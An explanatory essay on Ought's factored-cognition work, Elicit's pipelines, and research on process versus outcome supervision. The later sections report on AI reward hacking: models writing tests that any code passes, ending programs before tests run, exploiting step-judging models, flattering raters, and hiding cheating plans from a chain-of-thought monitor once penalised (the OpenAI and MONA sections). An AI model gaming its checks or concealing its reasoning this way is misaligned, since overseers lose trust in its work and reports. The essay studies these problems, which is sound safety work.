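1. Elicit drops words like "the" and "and" and sends the remaining keywords to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. It gets back the titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 results.
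2. A small version of GPT-3 ranks these papers by their relevance to the question. A finetuned version of T5, a Google language model, then does a second ranking, and Elicit keeps the top eight papers.
3. A larger GPT-3 model reads each of the eight abstracts and writes a one-sentence summary of what it implies about the question.
4. Other models fill in whatever columns the user adds to the table of results, such as the number of participants or the dose.
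5. A much simpler program, which looks only at which words occur, marks the randomised controlled trials. These are studies that assign people to a treatment or a comparison group by chance.
6. If the user opens one of the papers, two more models go through later papers that cite it and pick out those most likely to criticise its methods.

Ought counted about ten subtasks. Its engineers wrote down only which tasks depend on which others, and the software worked out the schedule. For example, summaries have to wait for the ranking, but the software can summarize several abstracts at once. A diagram of the tasks with arrows for these dependencies is called a task graph.

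The schedule matters because the largest models took more than a second per request. Eight papers with five columns each need 40 requests, which would take at least 40 seconds if run one after another. If the requests don't depend on each other, they can all run at once and take little longer than the slowest one. Elicit also showed each result as soon as it was ready, so the titles appeared before the summaries.

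Mistakes early in the graph affect everything after them. For example, the keyword search might miss a study of ferrous sulfate, a common iron supplement, because the study never uses the words in the question, and no later task can recover it. Ought was about to replace the keyword search with one that compares meanings.

None of the tasks answers the question about iron. The user gets a table of eight rows, each about one abstract, and has to draw their own conclusion. Ought first called the summary column "Answer to your question" but renamed it "Takeaway from abstract" because the old name sounded too strong. One row might report that iron reduces anaemia in pregnant women, and another that it upsets people's stomachs. Whether either finding matters to this user depends largely on whether they lack iron, which none of the tasks covers. At best, a column on each study's participants lets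 users check whether those people were like them.

### How the workflow differs from the experiments

| | Mosaic, 2018 | Pitchfork games, 2019 | Movie-review arguments | Elicit, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the split | Each participant | Each judge, by asking questions | The expert who writes the argument | Engineers, in advance |
| Depth | Recursive, with no set limit | Recursive, until a judge has no more questions | At most two levels | One fixed graph |
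| What one worker gets | A workspace and any pointers they open | At most 650 characters | One step, with quotes and rebuttals | Usually the question and one paper's title and abstract |
| Who combines the answers | Whoever continues the workspace | The judge who asked | A fixed rule | Mostly the user |

Mosaic participants had only seconds to word each new subquestion, but Elicit's engineers write an instruction once and can test it on many abstracts before anyone relies on it. An instruction to summarise what an abstract implies about a question also makes sense without knowledge of the other tasks.

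Elicit's material is also easier to divide. A quote from a film review can lose its meaning outside its paragraph, but scientists write abstracts to be read on their own. An abstract already condenses much of the context into a short text, which Mosaic participants had to do for each other.

The pipeline kept the small, mostly independent tasks of factored cognition. For example, the model that summarises one of eight abstracts has no access to the other seven or to the user's reasons for asking.

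The pipeline did not keep the recursion, in which anyone who receives a subquestion can ask subquestions of their own. In Elicit, a model that gets an ambiguous abstract can't ask for the methods section or pass part of the problem on. Extra computing therefore lets Elicit cover more papers and more columns, whereas in the tree of assistants it allowed more thought about a single question. In 2022, Ought called Elicit an implementation of factored cognition. That was fair with respect to the size of the tasks, but it overstated how far Elicit implemented the methods meant to make small tasks add up to something large.

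Ought planned to restore some of this by letting Elicit split questions itself. In Ought's example, a researcher asks of a paper, "What was the effect?" Elicit would first list the populations in the study, then the treatments each population received, then the outcomes measured for each pair of population and treatment. It would then ask for the size and significance of every effect. Two populations, three treatments and four outcomes give 24 combinations, and two questions about each make 48. Engineers can't draw the graph of questions beforehand, because its shape depends on the answers to the earlier ones.

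In Ought's other example, the researcher asks how caffeine affects longevity. Elicit would propose a procedure:

- find the 1,000 most relevant papers;
- drop those published before 2015 or so;
- look for randomised controlled trials related to longevity;
- keep the trials with at least 100 participants;
- keep the trials done on humans.

Each step is sensible, but together they might leave no studies, since researchers can rarely assign people to drink coffee for decades and record when they die. Ought wanted the researcher to be able to change the procedure before Elicit ran it. A researcher who knows the field would drop the requirement for randomised trials, or look for trials that measure an outcome that changes faster than lifespan.

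Byun and Stuhlmüller described a longer-term version in an essay for the OECD. They thought a researcher might run a laboratory of AI assistants within ten years. Some would do simple jobs like extracting references from papers, while others would advise on what to delegate and pass tasks to further assistants. The researcher could open any subtask to see what had gone wrong. This is close to Ought's original tree, with a person as the architect at the top.

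### A debugger and a tutorial

Ought continued to work outside Elicit on programs that split questions more freely. In September 2022 it released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a tool for writing and debugging programs that make many language-model calls, and the Factored Cognition Primer, a tutorial on writing them.

Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer* calls these programs recipes. It starts with simpler material and works up to research papers. One recipe checks each paragraph of a paper in parallel for relevance to a question, then answers the question from the most relevant ones. A later chapter covers amplification, in which a model asks and answers subquestions before replying, and can do the same for each subquestion. The Primer therefore included the recursion that Elicit's workflow lacked, in programs short enough for one person to write while following a tutorial.

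ICE records every step of such a program as it runs. The developer sees a tree of calls, can list all calls of the same kind, and can open any call to read the exact prompt and reply. Ought's 2018 program Patchwork kept a similar tree, but it did not show which hidden text a worker had opened before replying. ICE's trace has no such gap, because a model call gets no text except its prompt. The trace does not show what happens inside the model between prompt and reply.

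### Iterated decomposition

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, set out Ought's method for improving such a program. The developer goes through five steps and repeats the last four until the results are good enough or the budget runs out:

1. Split the task in the simplest way that works, for instance into finding the most relevant paragraph of a paper and answering from it.
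2. Run the program on papers for which people have already written down the right answers.
3. Score the results.
4. Look through the wrong answers in ICE to see which subtask failed.
5. Fix that subtask by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewording its instructions.

The team at Ought started from the method Elicit was then using to answer questions about papers. A ranking model picked one paragraph, and a GPT-3 model answered from it. They tried to improve on this for questions that Elicit's users ask about clinical trials, and then tested the result on QASPER, a collection of questions about papers on language processing. The scores are the share of right answers on test papers that they had not used for development:

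| Question | Answers tested | Elicit's method | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions from QASPER | 100 | 38% | 69% |

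For example, Elicit misjudged whether 14 of the 48 trials had used a placebo. All 14 had, and in every case the ranking model had failed to pick the paragraph that showed this most clearly. Reppert and colleagues replaced this step with two lines of reasoning they had noticed themselves using when reading such papers. One identified the groups in the trial and checked whether any looked like a placebo group. The other checked whether each paragraph suggested a placebo, then combined the results.

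The ICE records showed that almost all the improvement came from going through every paragraph. Whenever the reasoning about groups found a placebo, the output of a follow-up step was that participants might be able to tell which group they were in, so the final verdict was "unclear". In one trial, the placebo came in a bottle identical to the drug's, and the model's answer was still that participants could tell. The reasoning about groups was the part most like an expert's reasoning, but it contributed almost nothing. Without a record of the steps, the team could easily have credited it with the success.

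A few lines of ordinary code classified 45 of the 48 trials correctly (94%), compared with 47 (98%) for the long chain of model calls. The code searched for phrases such as "open-label", which means that everyone knows who gets which treatment, and then for the word "placebo". It scored only 10% on describing the placebo, against 65% for the chain, and Reppert and colleagues expected keywords to fail on questions that papers answer in many wordings. But the chain's 98% on classification is, on its own, weak evidence that the task needed a language model.

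The test on describing placebos was also very small. The improvement from 25% to 65% was an increase from 5 right answers to 13. Reppert and colleagues put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at 2.5%. They also corrected errors in the official answers that they happened to notice during testing, which may have raised their program's score a little if they looked hardest at the cases it got wrong.

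The question about sticking to the treatment, or adherence, is the most informative one, because papers discuss it in many different ways or not at all. The papers contained the answer in only 56 of the 135 test cases, so replying "not mentioned" every time would have scored about 59%, better than Elicit's 53%. Elicit wrongly replied "not mentioned" in 51 of those 56 cases, while the best new method did so in only 18. But the new method claimed to find something that wasn't there 12 times, compared with 6 for Elicit. For someone doing a literature review, the improvement is much larger than the rise from 53% to 70% suggests.

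About half of the gain in accuracy, from 53% to 61%, came from a better way of choosing paragraphs. For each paragraph, the program gave GPT-3 the text and the question, and measured how probable GPT-3 found the reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If the words (more exactly, the word fragments) of that reply have the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, each given the words before it, the score is

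(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

The score is an average probability per word. A paragraph that scores 0.9 is probably irrelevant, and one that scores 0.3 probably contains something relevant. The program kept every paragraph below a cut-off instead of only the best one, which raised the share of relevant paragraphs it found on adherence from 9% to 76%. The other half of the improvement, from 61% to 70%, came from adding examples to the prompt for the final answer. These examples showed how experts had answered the same question for other papers, which taught the model to give figures where the paper had them.

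Further splitting did not always help. One extra step looked at all the selected paragraphs together and removed those that seemed unnecessary. This raised accuracy on experiments from 55% to 60%, but lowered it from 78% to 70% on groups and from 61% to 54% on adherence. Another step addressed a problem also seen in Mosaic, that a fragment often can't be understood without the text around it. It rewrote paragraphs to make sense alone, adding missing context in square brackets. That helped with experiments but made adherence worse, because most paragraphs about adherence were already clear and the additions only distracted the model.

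The method that worked best for adherence also worked best for QASPER, without any redesign. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that a decomposition can be useful beyond the questions it was developed for. The decomposition is also quite simple, since it picks paragraphs and then answers. Reppert and colleagues acknowledged that nearly all the decompositions in earlier work, and to some extent their own, were fairly simple even when they made hundreds of calls. They expected language models eventually to design the decompositions, find the errors and repair the programs, with people still able in principle to follow the process.

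### How Elicit divides work now

Elicit introduced a workflow for systematic reviews in February 2025, according to the University of British Columbia's wiki. A systematic review is a literature review that follows an explicit procedure, so that another team could repeat it. According to Elicit, people doing such a review start with up to 20,000 papers and narrow them down in stages to between 30 and 100, and then a team of three to five extracts the data. Elicit's workflow has the same stages, which its help pages list as setting up the review, gathering papers, screening them, extracting data and producing a report.

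This workflow is the fixed pipeline of 2022 on a larger scale. According to the UBC Wiki, it handles up to 500 papers instead of eight. It adopts a division of labour that medical researchers had settled on long before language models existed. Elicit suggests the criteria for including a paper, so a model now helps define the questions in the small tasks. Elicit also combines the results into a report, which the 2022 workflow left to the user. In May 2026 Elicit adapted the workflow to PRISMA 2020, a widely used standard for reporting systematic reviews, and called it "reproducible, traceable, and auditable at every step". That is much easier to promise because the stages run in the same order for every question.

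Elicit's other approach is less rigid. In December 2025 it introduced research agents, which are language models that choose each action, such as running a search or reading a document, based on what they have found so far. In June 2026 Elicit announced that its agent could do significantly more work and draw on more sources of data. It also replaced its limits on the number of workflows with a monthly usage allowance. A likely reason is that an agent decides how much work to do, so its cost is harder to predict than that of a workflow with fixed stages.

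Agents move the choice of how to split a question from the engineers back to the worker, as in Mosaic. Mosaic's participants saw one workspace and forgot it afterwards, but an agent normally keeps a record of its earlier steps. This makes it more like one person working for a long time, the arrangement factored cognition was supposed to replace. An agent can also hand out small, separate tasks, like the person at the top of Ought's tree.

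Since March 2026, other companies' agents have been able to call Elicit's search and reports. When an agent does this, Elicit's entire pipeline is one subtask in a plan that Elicit did not create and has no access to.

### Does splitting still pay?

Reppert and colleagues thought that splitting tasks helped mostly by getting the model to make better use of long papers. The GPT-3 model they used could handle 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, including its reply, and most papers are longer than that. When they put as much of the paper as would fit into one prompt and asked about the placebo, the model classified 69% of trials correctly, about the same as Elicit's old method. Current models can take in a whole paper at once, and often dozens, so this advantage is probably much smaller now. Reppert and colleagues anticipated this. They wrote that language models were still weak enough for complex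 tasks to need several calls, and that training on final results would eventually perform better unless somebody built better tools for splitting tasks.

Elicit can also improve by using a better model, without changing how it divides the work. In December 2025, Elicit reported that Claude Opus 4.5, then new, extracted data and wrote reports better than three rival models and made things up less often.

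Splitting can also help when a task has too many steps to do at once, even if all the text fits. EleutherAI, an open research group, tested this with GPT-3 on sums such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. The model got 15% of the simplest sums right when asked for the answer directly, and 66% when its examples showed one operation per line and it could write out its work the same way. Padding the direct question with blank spaces did not help, so the extra length alone did not cause the improvement.

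The benefit did not last as the sums grew:

| Levels of nesting | Direct answer | One step at a time | Share of written steps that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% | 34% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% | 59% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% | 80% |

The answer is right only if every step is right, and the steps became harder. In a branching version, where one model call split up a function and others computed the parts, accuracy dropped from 22% to under 1% over three levels. Today's models could do these sums easily, but the pattern still applies to tasks that are hard for them now.

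Press and colleagues, whose work Reppert and colleagues summarise, found that when a model answered every subquestion correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Having the model write out its reasoning lowered that rate, and having it ask and answer follow-up questions lowered it further. A model or user could likewise draw a wrong conclusion from an Elicit table full of correct summaries.

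Voting, which Ought considered in 2019, is the remedy for errors in single steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied it to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each model call produced one candidate move, and the program repeated the call until one move led every other by a set number of votes, *k*.

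If a call is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes go to the same move, the wrong move wins with probability

1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*)

Suppose that *p* is 99%. Without voting, a run of a million moves is almost certain to fail. With *k* = 3, a step goes wrong about once in 970,000 times, so roughly a third of runs would contain no error. With *k* = 4, a step goes wrong about once in 96 million times, and 99% of runs would succeed, using about four calls per move. Raising *k* slightly therefore lets a chain of small calls finish much longer tasks.

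This is the best case for factored cognition so far, and it depends on conditions that research questions rarely meet. The prompt contained a rule for finding the next move, so people had already worked out how to split the task. Each call also received the position of the disks and the previous move, which was all the information it needed. In Ought's movie-review experiment, by contrast, some quotes would have misled almost any voter.

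In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with groups of agents. On financial analysis, where agents can look into separate matters at the same time, a group with a coordinator did about 80% better than one agent. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every arrangement of several agents did 39% to 70% worse than one agent.

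Reading eight abstracts about iron is like the financial work, because no summary depends on another. Splitting it up still makes sense, if only because it is faster and a mistake about one paper doesn't spread to the next. Deciding what the eight papers together mean for a particular person is much more like planning, because a finding about anaemia changes how to read a finding about side effects, and both depend on the person's own iron levels. A single model with all eight papers and the person's blood test would probably do this better than eight models that each have one paper.

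## Supervising the process instead of the outcome

Stuhlmüller and Byun published the argument behind Elicit's design in April 2022, in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. It places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process supervision, which judges each step of the work, to outcome supervision, which judges only the final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that almost nothing in it was new, and they credited most of what was new to Christiano and DeepMind's Jonathan Uesato.

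### Parts that only look meaningful

Their example of the outcome end is MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at expert level although nobody gave it human games or the rules. MuZero has three neural networks:

- one turns the position on the board into a list of numbers, called a state;
- one takes a state and a move and returns the next state;
- one takes a state and estimates how good it is and which moves are worth trying.

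To consider a move, MuZero runs the networks in that order. Training adjusts all three together so that the moves MuZero plays earn high rewards. The second list of numbers doesn't have to describe the board after the move, as long as the third network can produce useful estimates from it. So although the second network looks like a model of how the game works, an engineer who searched it for a rule about how a bishop moves might not find one.

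Engineers could trust the James Webb Space Telescope without ever having watched one unfold in space because they understood each module and the plan for deploying it. Ought wanted people to trust a literature review in the same way. For a question about iron supplements, Stuhlmüller and Byun sketched a process that starts by clarifying what kind of iron and what benefit the person has in mind. The person then finds papers, checks whether each study's participants were similar and its risk of bias acceptable, and combines the studies that pass. If none pass, they relax the question and start again. In 2022, Elicit automated only the middle of this process.

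Ought expected most systems to end up somewhere between the two ends, and gave these examples:

| Task | Outcome supervision | Process supervision | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Adjust one network until users rate the results highly | Split "Is this result trustworthy?" into questions such as whether the author is an expert, with a model for each | Keep the split, but use ratings to decide how much each answer counts |
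| Answering questions | Train one network to go from question to answer | Train separate models to write search queries, pick extracts and summarise, each on human examples | Keep the separate models, but train the queries on ratings of the final answer |
| Business adviser | Learn whichever decisions raise profits | Learn decisions that a well-informed person approves beforehand | Copy human decisions, but use predicted profits to choose between equally good ones |

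### Two reasons to prefer process

Ought's first reason for supervising process was that many important tasks, including AI policy, have no outcomes to train on, a problem it had already met with eye surgery and long-range forecasts. Other tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation, produce outcomes quickly. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will become good at persuasion long before it becomes good at policy, which Ought considered dangerous. If people can split a 30-year question into pieces that take an hour, they can judge the pieces now.

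The other reason was about very capable systems. Nobody can write down an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on substitutes such as ratings, which measure whether results seem good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected that a capable enough system would eventually find it easier to raise its ratings by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing good work. If people instead build each component because they have an argument that it will do its job, the system has no overall score to game. Stuhlmüller and Byun called this "safety by construction". They also thought a model that does a small task with little computation and memory has less room to develop knowledge that people cannot follow.

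This argument works better for the whole system than for its steps, because each step is scored separately. If people reward a model for its summaries, the model has the same incentive to write summaries that seem good. Ought's case depends on people being much better at judging a sentence against one abstract than at judging a whole literature review. That is plausible for abstracts, but Ought's judges had often misjudged single steps of an argument about a film review.

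### Which kind of system would win

Ought also predicted that developers would find it hard to move away from either kind of system once they had built a lot on it, and called both kinds attractors. Developers are drawn towards outcomes because they can take a pipeline of meaningful parts, measure its overall quality and adjust every part to raise that number, which almost always gives a better result by that measure.

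Suppose Elicit had tuned its ranking and summarising models together on user ratings, and users liked confident sentences. The ranking model would learn to favour abstracts that are easy to summarise confidently, and the summarising model would learn to write confident sentences. The ranking would no longer reflect relevance, and nobody could check either model separately on its own task.

Ought's argument for a pull towards process was more speculative. An advanced system might have one part that proposes changes and another that evaluates them. If the first part proposed adjusting some weights just because results would improve, the second would reject the change because it would blur what each component is for. Ought admitted that this pull is much weaker, since it works only within a single system and needs a fairly clear line between components that have their own role and those that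 don't.

In 2022, Ought thought process-based systems were ahead of outcome-based ones, because most software used machine learning only for small steps such as ranking. It also knew that end-to-end training had beaten more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. A reader of Ought's summary for the Effective Altruism Forum suggested counting human brains too, which seem to be shaped mostly by outcomes and hard to inspect. Ought thought we would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transforms society.

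### Why would anyone keep the parts separate?

Ivan Vendrov, replying on LessWrong, did not believe in the second attractor. A part that rejects improvements would certainly keep a system process-based, but he asked why the system's maintainers would add one when they face strong pressure to tune everything for results. Another reader answered that a system tuned only for results may misbehave when conditions differ from its training, which gives the maintainers their own reason to add it. This is a good reason to test a system widely, but a company that did so might still tune it end to end.

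Vendrov thought cost was a better reason. Someone building a robotic arm could train one network to go from camera images to motor commands, but joining a general vision network to a general action network would probably be much cheaper, because many other products share the cost of training each one. He was largely right about Elicit, which buys its strongest models from companies that spread the cost of training over many customers. However, parts can be cheap and reusable without being understandable.

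He also doubted that process-based systems are easier to predict as they become more complex. He thought he could probably predict the failures of a system optimised for a known outcome in a known environment better than those of an equally good program with thousands of lines of human-written code. He suspected that people should spend their limited time on specifying the outcome better.

Ought's later work partly supports him, since Reppert and colleagues needed the records of each step to see which part of their placebo program produced its results. But Vendrov's comparison works best where the outcome is clear. Anyone can predict that a chess program will try to win, but it is much harder to predict how a system trained for approval will try to get it, which was the case Ought worried about.

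Vendrov's last question was whether a fine-tuned model has the safety profile of a process-based system or an outcome-based one. This mattered to Ought because several models in Elicit's pipeline were fine-tuned.

### One-sentence answers

In late 2021, Ought worked on a single step of the pipeline, the one-sentence summary of an abstract. It first prompted GPT-3 with a few examples. The summaries were often irrelevant or hard to understand, and they sometimes contained claims that the abstract did not support. Because GPT-3 could have copied the most relevant sentence word for word instead, Ought called the model capable but unaligned.

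Ought then fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers. The sentences became more relevant and easier to understand, but at first the model invented more claims. Ought did not explain why. One likely reason is that a few example answers went slightly beyond their abstracts, which would have taught the model to do the same. If an abstract reports only that iron reduced anaemia, and the example answer adds that the women felt less tired, the model learns to add plausible details. A series of fine-tuning runs on better and better examples reduced the number of invented claims without making the sentences less relevant, which would fit this explanation.

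By April 2022, Ought was using a version of GPT-3's largest model that it had fine-tuned on roughly 2,000 examples, each consisting of a question, an abstract and a takeaway. About 10% of the sentences the model generated still misrepresented their abstracts, which Ought considered unacceptable. If mistakes in different rows are independent, a table of eight papers has about a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of containing at least one. Ought told users to treat Elicit's output as 80–90% accurate and tried to make Elicit omit an answer rather than give a wrong one.

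Ought supervised only the sentence the model wrote, training it to write sentences like those in the examples. The model wrote down no reasoning between the abstract and the sentence that anyone could have supervised. This is outcome supervision of a very small task, but it is process supervision of the literature review as a whole, because nobody needed to know whether the review reached the right conclusion about iron.

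The answer to Vendrov's question therefore depends on how much work happens inside one step. Stuhlmüller and Byun had similarly conceded that every neural network is outcome-based to some extent. The arrangement is fairly safe for a summary because a person can find a mistake by reading one abstract. It would be much less safe if a single step covered a whole review.

Ought had several ideas for the remaining 10%. It could train other models to check the sentences, split the checking into smaller questions, let models vote or debate, or use reinforcement learning to reward a model for results that people prefer. In 2023, Elicit's *Factored Verification* questioned this last method, partly because earlier research had found that it can make models flatter people. GPT-4 already outperformed the average person on many academic tasks, so an ordinary rater might also miss an error in a technical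 summary.

### Tests on mathematics

Researchers can compare process and outcome supervision directly in mathematics, because people know the right final answers and can also judge each line of working. Uesato, Kushman, Kumar and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind did this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

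One model was fine-tuned on worked solutions written by people, which was treated as process supervision. Another was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded it only when its final answer was right. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 22.3% with process supervision and 23.5% with outcome supervision. Outcome supervision needed far less human labour, because people only had to provide a number for each problem instead of a full solution.

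Among solutions with the right final answer, 19.8% of those from the outcome-supervised model contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 11.4% for the model that had learned from worked solutions. A model asked for the number of pens in two boxes of two might add the number of boxes to the number of pens in each, get 4, and receive the full reward. With the best combinations of methods, 12.7% of final answers were wrong, and 3.4% of right answers came with faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found that models trained to predict whether a final answer was right also judged individual steps fairly well. This favors outcome supervision, though it may happen mainly where checking the steps is the easiest way to tell whether an answer is right, as in simple arithmetic.

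*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju, Burda and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, compared process and outcome supervision on harder competition problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people labelled each step as right, wrong or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. One scoring model learned from these labels, while another learned only from whether final answers were right. For each of 500 test problems, each scoring model picked one of 1,860 solutions. The step-by-step scorer's pick was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the other scorer's pick and 69.6% for the most common answer.

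The step-by-step scorer rated a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was right. Small doubts about several steps could therefore add up, which they could not under the weakest-link rule in Ought's movie-review experiment. The step-by-step scorer and the outcome scorer learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison was not entirely fair, but a smaller experiment that corrected for this gave the same ranking.

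These experiments support Ought's claim that judging steps catches errors that judging answers misses, but they provide little evidence about its other claims. Ought cared most about tasks without known answers, while the experiments used math problems with known answers. The models also wrote each solution in one go with the whole problem in view, so the experiments did not test splitting work into separate tasks. Lightman and colleagues used their scorers only to choose between finished solutions, so they did not test how reliable a scorer remains when a model is trained against it.

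### Models trained on final answers

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of what people now call reasoning models. These models learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI did not publish how it scored o1's work. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published much more about its own scoring in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its experimental model R1-Zero received rewards for a correct final result and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but not for the individual reasoning steps. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

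DeepSeek had also tried to reward individual steps and given up. Outside simple cases, it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was right. When a model judged the steps, the model being trained learned to exploit it. Lightman and colleagues' results had favored supervising steps about a year and a half earlier, but they used 800,000 human labels and did not train a model against the scorer. DeepSeek's experience weakens Ought's hope that process supervision could compete, at least in fields where computers can check answers, though Ought had never claimed an advantage in those fields.

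Elicit's *Against RL* appeared about ten days after DeepSeek's paper. It accepted that reinforcement learning had many successes still to come, but objected that each example teaches the model very little. When a new Elicit feature fails, a person can learn a lot from that one failure by working out whether users didn't want it, the design was bad or it got slower after launch. *Against RL* also argued that reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning harder to read. DeepSeek had admitted that R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to follow and mixed languages. The most serious objection was that a blind search for whatever earns rewards leads to cheating, which could be catastrophic once systems can plan well.

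Elicit wanted a kind of learning in which a system deliberates about what a piece of evidence should change, but it did not yet know how to build it. It also required that any replacement be able to find surprising answers like Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which commentators at first took for a mistake. This requirement is awkward for process supervision, because a supervisor who approved only moves that looked right to people would probably have rejected Move 37. A system might have been able to explain the move in smaller steps, but nobody has shown that this works for moves of that kind.

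### Approving a step without rewarding what comes later

The main idea of Ought's essay survived in a more precise form. In 2023, *Thoughts on process-based supervision* examined the proposal as described by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who cited Stuhlmüller and Byun but got the idea mainly from Christiano. A January 2025 note on the post gives the idea's newer name, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

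Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested it in *MONA*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model's action at step *t* gets credit for every reward that follows. Leaving out the usual discount for later rewards, the score for that action is

*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

MONA replaces everything after the first term with a judgement by an overseer, who looks ahead and estimates how good the action is:

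*r*ₜ + approval(*t*)

The model is short-sighted because later results never change its score. The overseer does the planning ahead.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code, then wrote the code, and was rewarded if the code passed its tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that almost any code would pass, because easy tests made the later reward easier to get. With MONA, the reward for the tests depended only on the overseer's approval, so the model gained nothing by making them easy. Farquhar and colleagues stress that the overseer did not have to notice the cheating, because a two-step plan never develops if the first step gets no credit for the second.

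Elicit's 2022 pipeline had the same protection for a simpler reason. Ought trained the summarising model on example sentences, and if an exaggerated summary later made a user happier with the whole table, that didn't feed back into the model's training. Outcomes could still influence the system through the developers, who kept whatever users liked, but this kind of optimisation is much slower and more visible.

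MONA leaves two problems unsolved. A model can still cheat within a single step by writing something that impresses the overseer but isn't good. And since the model learns only what the overseer can recognise as good, it may end up less capable than a model trained on outcomes.

### Penalising visible thoughts

One way to supervise a reasoning model's process is to judge the reasoning it writes down. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), tested this with a model trained on programming tasks and rewarded when its code passed the tests. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending the program before the tests could run, and it often stated the plan in its reasoning. A weaker model that read the reasoning caught 95% of these cheats, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions.

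They then penalised the model whenever the monitor found a cheating plan in its reasoning. Mild penalties helped a little. Under strong penalties, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, so the monitor could no longer detect it. The researchers recommended using the visible reasoning only for monitoring, not for training.

This shows which steps are safe to judge, but it doesn't refute Ought's proposal. In Elicit's pipeline, each task receives only the previous task's output, so the next task doesn't get anything a summary leaves out. A model's written thoughts are different because the network can also carry information it never writes down, so training can change the written thoughts without changing what the model does.

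### The models Elicit uses

Elicit has continued to describe itself in Ought's terms. In October 2023 it named process supervision as one of its two main contributions to AI safety, and one of its help pages still lists process supervision among the company's methods for preventing made-up answers. But the models in its pipeline have changed completely.

Elicit's *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 won Elicit's tests on extracting data and writing reports, and that paying customers got it in late November 2025. The model extracted data with 96.5% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Times Higher Education's *Beyond search* describes Elicit as using different versions of ChatGPT and Claude for different parts of the research process. Elicit did not name the model behind the Research Agent it launched in August 2026.

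*Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Claude Opus 4.5 as a hybrid reasoning model, which can either answer quickly or reason at length first. Anthropic did not disclose the details of its training, so outsiders cannot know how much of it rewarded final results. Some of it almost certainly did. Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* studied how models learn to cheat on programming tasks taken from the company's real training, and such tasks reward a model when its code passes tests.

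Elicit therefore runs models trained partly on outcomes inside a pipeline that people designed. Stuhlmüller and Byun put a similar arrangement, proposed by the researcher Eric Drexler, somewhere in the middle of their spectrum. In Drexler's proposal, many AI services each have a clear role, but training on outcomes shapes each one.

### What still applies inside a designed pipeline

Ought's claim about long tasks still applies in a weaker form. Elicit's *BioDecisionBench* describes 40 tasks about drug development decisions, which often have to be made years before their results are known. One task asks whether a hospital network should fund a trial of giving cancer immunotherapy earlier in the day. The scoring guide lists 31 points that a good answer should cover, including that patients who live near the hospital tend to get earlier appointments and may survive longer for other reasons.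 This is close to the process-supervised business adviser, since advice is judged by what a careful person could have known beforehand.

Elicit's agent covered 76.6% of such points, and Claude Opus 5, working without Elicit's software, covered 68.7%. Claude's score counts against the strong version of Ought's claim, because a general-purpose model did fairly well on decisions without outcome data, so what models learn elsewhere evidently carries over. The gap supports a milder version. The agent's model writes an answer, a second model criticises it using written guidance on common reasoning errors, and the first model revises it. Without this procedure, the agent did no better than its rivals in preliminary tests.

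Elicit built both the agent and the test, and three language models did the scoring. It is also unclear what Elicit trained. Elicit (2026) states in its product log that "models are trained on" the benchmark, and it calls its harness, the software around the model, "trained to avoid reasoning mistakes", but its account of the test mentions no training. The log entry may be loosely worded, but if it is accurate, part of the agent's lead comes from training on the benchmark. Elicit would also be rewarding models for high scores from other models, an arrangement that Stuhlmüller and Byun expected systems to game.

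Safety by construction applies only to the connections between steps. Elicit decides what each task receives and passes on, and it can replace one company's model with another's because the tasks exchange human-readable text. MuZero's networks could not be swapped this way. But the essay also required people to understand each component, or at least to have good arguments, when building it, that it would do its job. Nobody can say this of a large reasoning model, which brings into every step whatever habits its training rewarded. A model has little opportunity to do harm with these habits when it copies a sample size out of a paper, but much more when it works for an hour with web access.

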